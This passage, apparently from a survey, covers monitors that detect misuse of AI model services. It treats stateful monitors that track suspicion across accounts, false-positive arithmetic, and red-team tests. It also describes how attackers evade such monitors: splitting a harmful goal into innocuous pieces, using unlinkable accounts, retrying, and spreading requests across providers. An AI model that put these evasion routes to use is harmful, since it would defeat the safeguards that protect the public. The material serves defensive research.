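| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
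| 10% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

At a 10% false-positive rate, a reviewer would go through more than 100 alarms to find one real attack. Even at 1%, eleven out of twelve flagged people have done nothing wrong, so an operator should not suspend accounts based on an alarm alone. A second, equally accurate check that made independent mistakes would raise the share of true alarms from 8% to about 89%, but real monitors' mistakes are rarely independent.

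Many current monitors cannot reach the lower rates. When Pramod and colleagues lowered the limit from 10% to 2%, five of six combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold on Gemma 4.

### Keeping evidence for each account

A user can send each piece of a harmful request in a new conversation, so an operator may want to carry evidence from one conversation to the next. If the operator checks only the last few dozen requests from each account, enough harmless requests will push the important ones out.

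Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues instead keep up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old they are. A small classifier scores every new request. The system then gives the new request and the stored ones to a larger model, which checks whether they form a pattern of misuse. If it finds one, the system denies the user's later requests. In the bookshop example, the questions about hands, coats and keys would stay on the list even if the reader asked 200 questions about other books in between.

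With Llama 3 70B as the larger model, this raised AUC from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86. With the trained Llama Guard, AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so most of the benefit depends on a model that can reason about the list. Mixing in harmless requests still raised false positives considerably. One likely reason is that heavy users give the system more requests to choose from, and the 30 most suspicious of 400 innocent requests will usually look worse than the 30 most suspicious of 40.

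### Grouping weak signals across accounts

An account-level record fails when one person uses several accounts. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers split their work into small tasks that looked innocent, and the company identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, automate that work while the requests are still arriving. Their stateful monitor has four stages:

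1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system turns the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to the most similar group of earlier requests, whichever accounts they came from.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious members, without duplicates.
4. If a new request is very suspicious, or enough moderate scores have built up in its group, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

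Comparing a request with a summary of each group takes far less work than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The language model in the last stage is slow, but few requests reach it, so about 99% of the simulated traffic had almost no extra delay.

The researchers hid attacks on computer systems among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

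| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Stateful | 66% | 1.5% |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. In one comparison, attackers completed 25 harmful steps before detection instead of 37. This measure treats a missed campaign as caught at its end, so part of the improvement comes from catching more campaigns, not from catching the same ones sooner.

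Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The operating points in the table don't clearly show the narrowing, since the stateful monitor is 11 points ahead at the larger scale and 6 to 12 points ahead at the smaller one. Both monitors catch fewer campaigns at the larger scale, partly because the false positive rate is stricter there. A large service may have well over 1,000 harmless conversations for each harmful one, a ratio the experiments did not reach. At a million harmless conversations a day, a false positive rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 wrongful refusals daily. An operator of that size would have to use the last stage to choose cases for review, or set much stricter thresholds and miss more attacks.

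In a two-month exercise, six people who knew fully how the monitor worked tried to attack it. For structural jailbreaks, the most useful finding was that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. It could do this because people looking for a form that gets through tend to try variations of it in many sessions, even under different user names. A filter that judges one exchange at a time can't use that repetition. The exercise also showed that the monitor sometimes put related requests in neighbouring groups, which delayed review, and kept ambiguous requests in a group's memory for too long, which caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems, but they acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

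### When honest users ask for the same pieces

In those experiments, the harmless traffic was ordinary coding and web tasks. Attacks are harder for a monitor to detect when many honest people want exactly what the attacker wants. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies that situation for an attacker who can use accounts that the service cannot link to each other.

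Imagine that 40 honest readers ask the bookshop about left-handed characters, 25 ask about grey coats and 10 ask about library keys. An attacker sends one request of each kind from three unconnected accounts. The shop can stop the attack by withholding any one of the three answers, so the least disruptive choice is to block all questions about keys, which turns away 10 honest readers. If it does so only half the time, it turns away five on average and lets the attack succeed half the time. In general, when the shop cannot tell the attacker's request from the honest ones, the lowest attack success rate it can achieve is

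1 − *B*/*D*

where *B* is the average number of honest requests it blocks and *D* is the number of honest requests for the rarest piece. If the shop will turn away at most 1% of the 75 honest requests, *B* is 0.75 and the attack still succeeds 92.5% of the time. A more intelligent monitor does no better, because the missing information is who will combine the answers, and that happens outside the service.

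If the shop's honest readers use long-standing accounts and the attacker uses new ones, the shop can use account age to help decide which requests to deny. In the researchers' data, such a rule could stop every attack on the first attempt while denying about 0.8% of honest requests for the same pieces. But this advantage disappears if the attacker can keep trying. With a 1% limit on denials, the attacker's success rate rises to 37% with two attempts per piece and 92% with sixteen.

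The researchers also tested ten defences on 91 programming tasks with 11,393 matching honest requests. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On unfamiliar tasks, when matching honest requests were plentiful, attacks succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time against every defence that stayed within these limits. When there was only one honest request for each attack request, a cumulative monitor based on the work of Chen, Joshi and colleagues cut first-attempt success to 40%, but success rose to 84% with five attempts.

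One of the ten was TwinGate (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), designed for traffic with no reliable user identities. It learns to place the pieces of one harmful goal close together, and uses a second, unmodified model to avoid confusing them with innocent requests on similar topics. In its designers' test, it caught more than 76% of harmful goals with a false positive rate below 0.2%. In the later test, it blocked nothing at the settings that met both limits. The designers' test included plenty of harmless traffic, but that traffic did not consist of requests for the same pieces the attackers wanted. The tasks also differed, which may explain some of the drop.

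The later tasks and honest requests are synthetic, so they cannot show how often real users ask for the same pieces as attackers. An operator can estimate this by splitting a few forbidden goals into pieces and counting how often similar requests occur in ordinary traffic. Restricting a rare piece will inconvenience few people, but if thousands of customers need a piece every day, a monitor that works only from the text has little chance of telling attackers from honest users.

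Honest users can also look coordinated. When a school assigns the mystery, 30 students may ask about left-handed characters in the same week from 30 accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied the related problem of detecting people who use many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy. A campaign stood out only if it was more distinctive than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week. In tests where attackers made up at least 14% of the accounts, the best monitors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks. When attackers made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and reliable. Groups running a harmless public test set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks.

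Khilar also points out that a monitor's false positive rate is easy to underestimate. One monitor raised no false alarms in 960 samples of traffic, but the samples came from only 24 different weeks. Traffic within a week is similar, so the data support only an upper limit of about 12% on the rate. Treating all 960 samples as independent would give a limit of about 0.3% by the rule of three. An operator should test a monitor over many weeks, including exam periods and product launches, before trusting its false positive rate.

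### Privacy, retention and other providers

Since text alone may not be enough, Sun, Zhao and colleagues suggest adding other evidence, such as reliable links between accounts, payment details, reputation, or credentials that preserve some privacy. An operator can also limit the number of attempts or reserve certain tools for authorised users. Links between accounts can make text-based monitoring much more useful. In Khilar's experiments, a monitor given 30% of the accounts in a campaign could find nearly all of the others, although it was also given the campaign's size.

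All of these measures burden honest people. Someone who wants to ask a medical or legal question anonymously may give up if the service demands identification, and someone without a bank card may be unable to pay. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that the monitoring is itself a form of surveillance. Monitoring across accounts is more intrusive than an ordinary filter because a model, and perhaps a human reviewer, reads one customer's requests to judge another's.

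Some designs reduce the exposure of users' data. *Clio* (2024) describes how Anthropic groups conversations by topic with privacy protections and restricts the results of safety investigations to authorised staff. One investigation found many accounts requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic, which turned out to be coordinated abuse. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues store only each user's 30 most suspicious requests rather than a full history. However, those may well be the requests the user would least like anyone to read, so the operator still needs strict access rules and a deletion date.

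The monitor can only find patterns in records that haven't been deleted. If the bookshop erases its records after 30 days, a reader who asks one question every two months never builds up a history. Some customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no data, and Anthropic excluded trusted organisations with such agreements from Clio's analysis. A provider could still check each of these customers' conversations while it is in progress, but would have to rely on the customer to look for patterns across conversations.

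An attacker can also send different pieces to different companies, as Kothamasu and colleagues note. In the earlier calculation, seven requests to one company raised the probability of an attack to 11%. If four go to one company and three to another, the probabilities are only 1.6% and 0.8%, so neither company has much reason to investigate. To reach 11%, the companies would have to share information about their users' requests, which would expose far more innocent people than attackers. Sharing information only about accounts that one company has already confirmed as abusive would be less intrusive, but it would miss attacks in which no company has enough evidence to start investigating.
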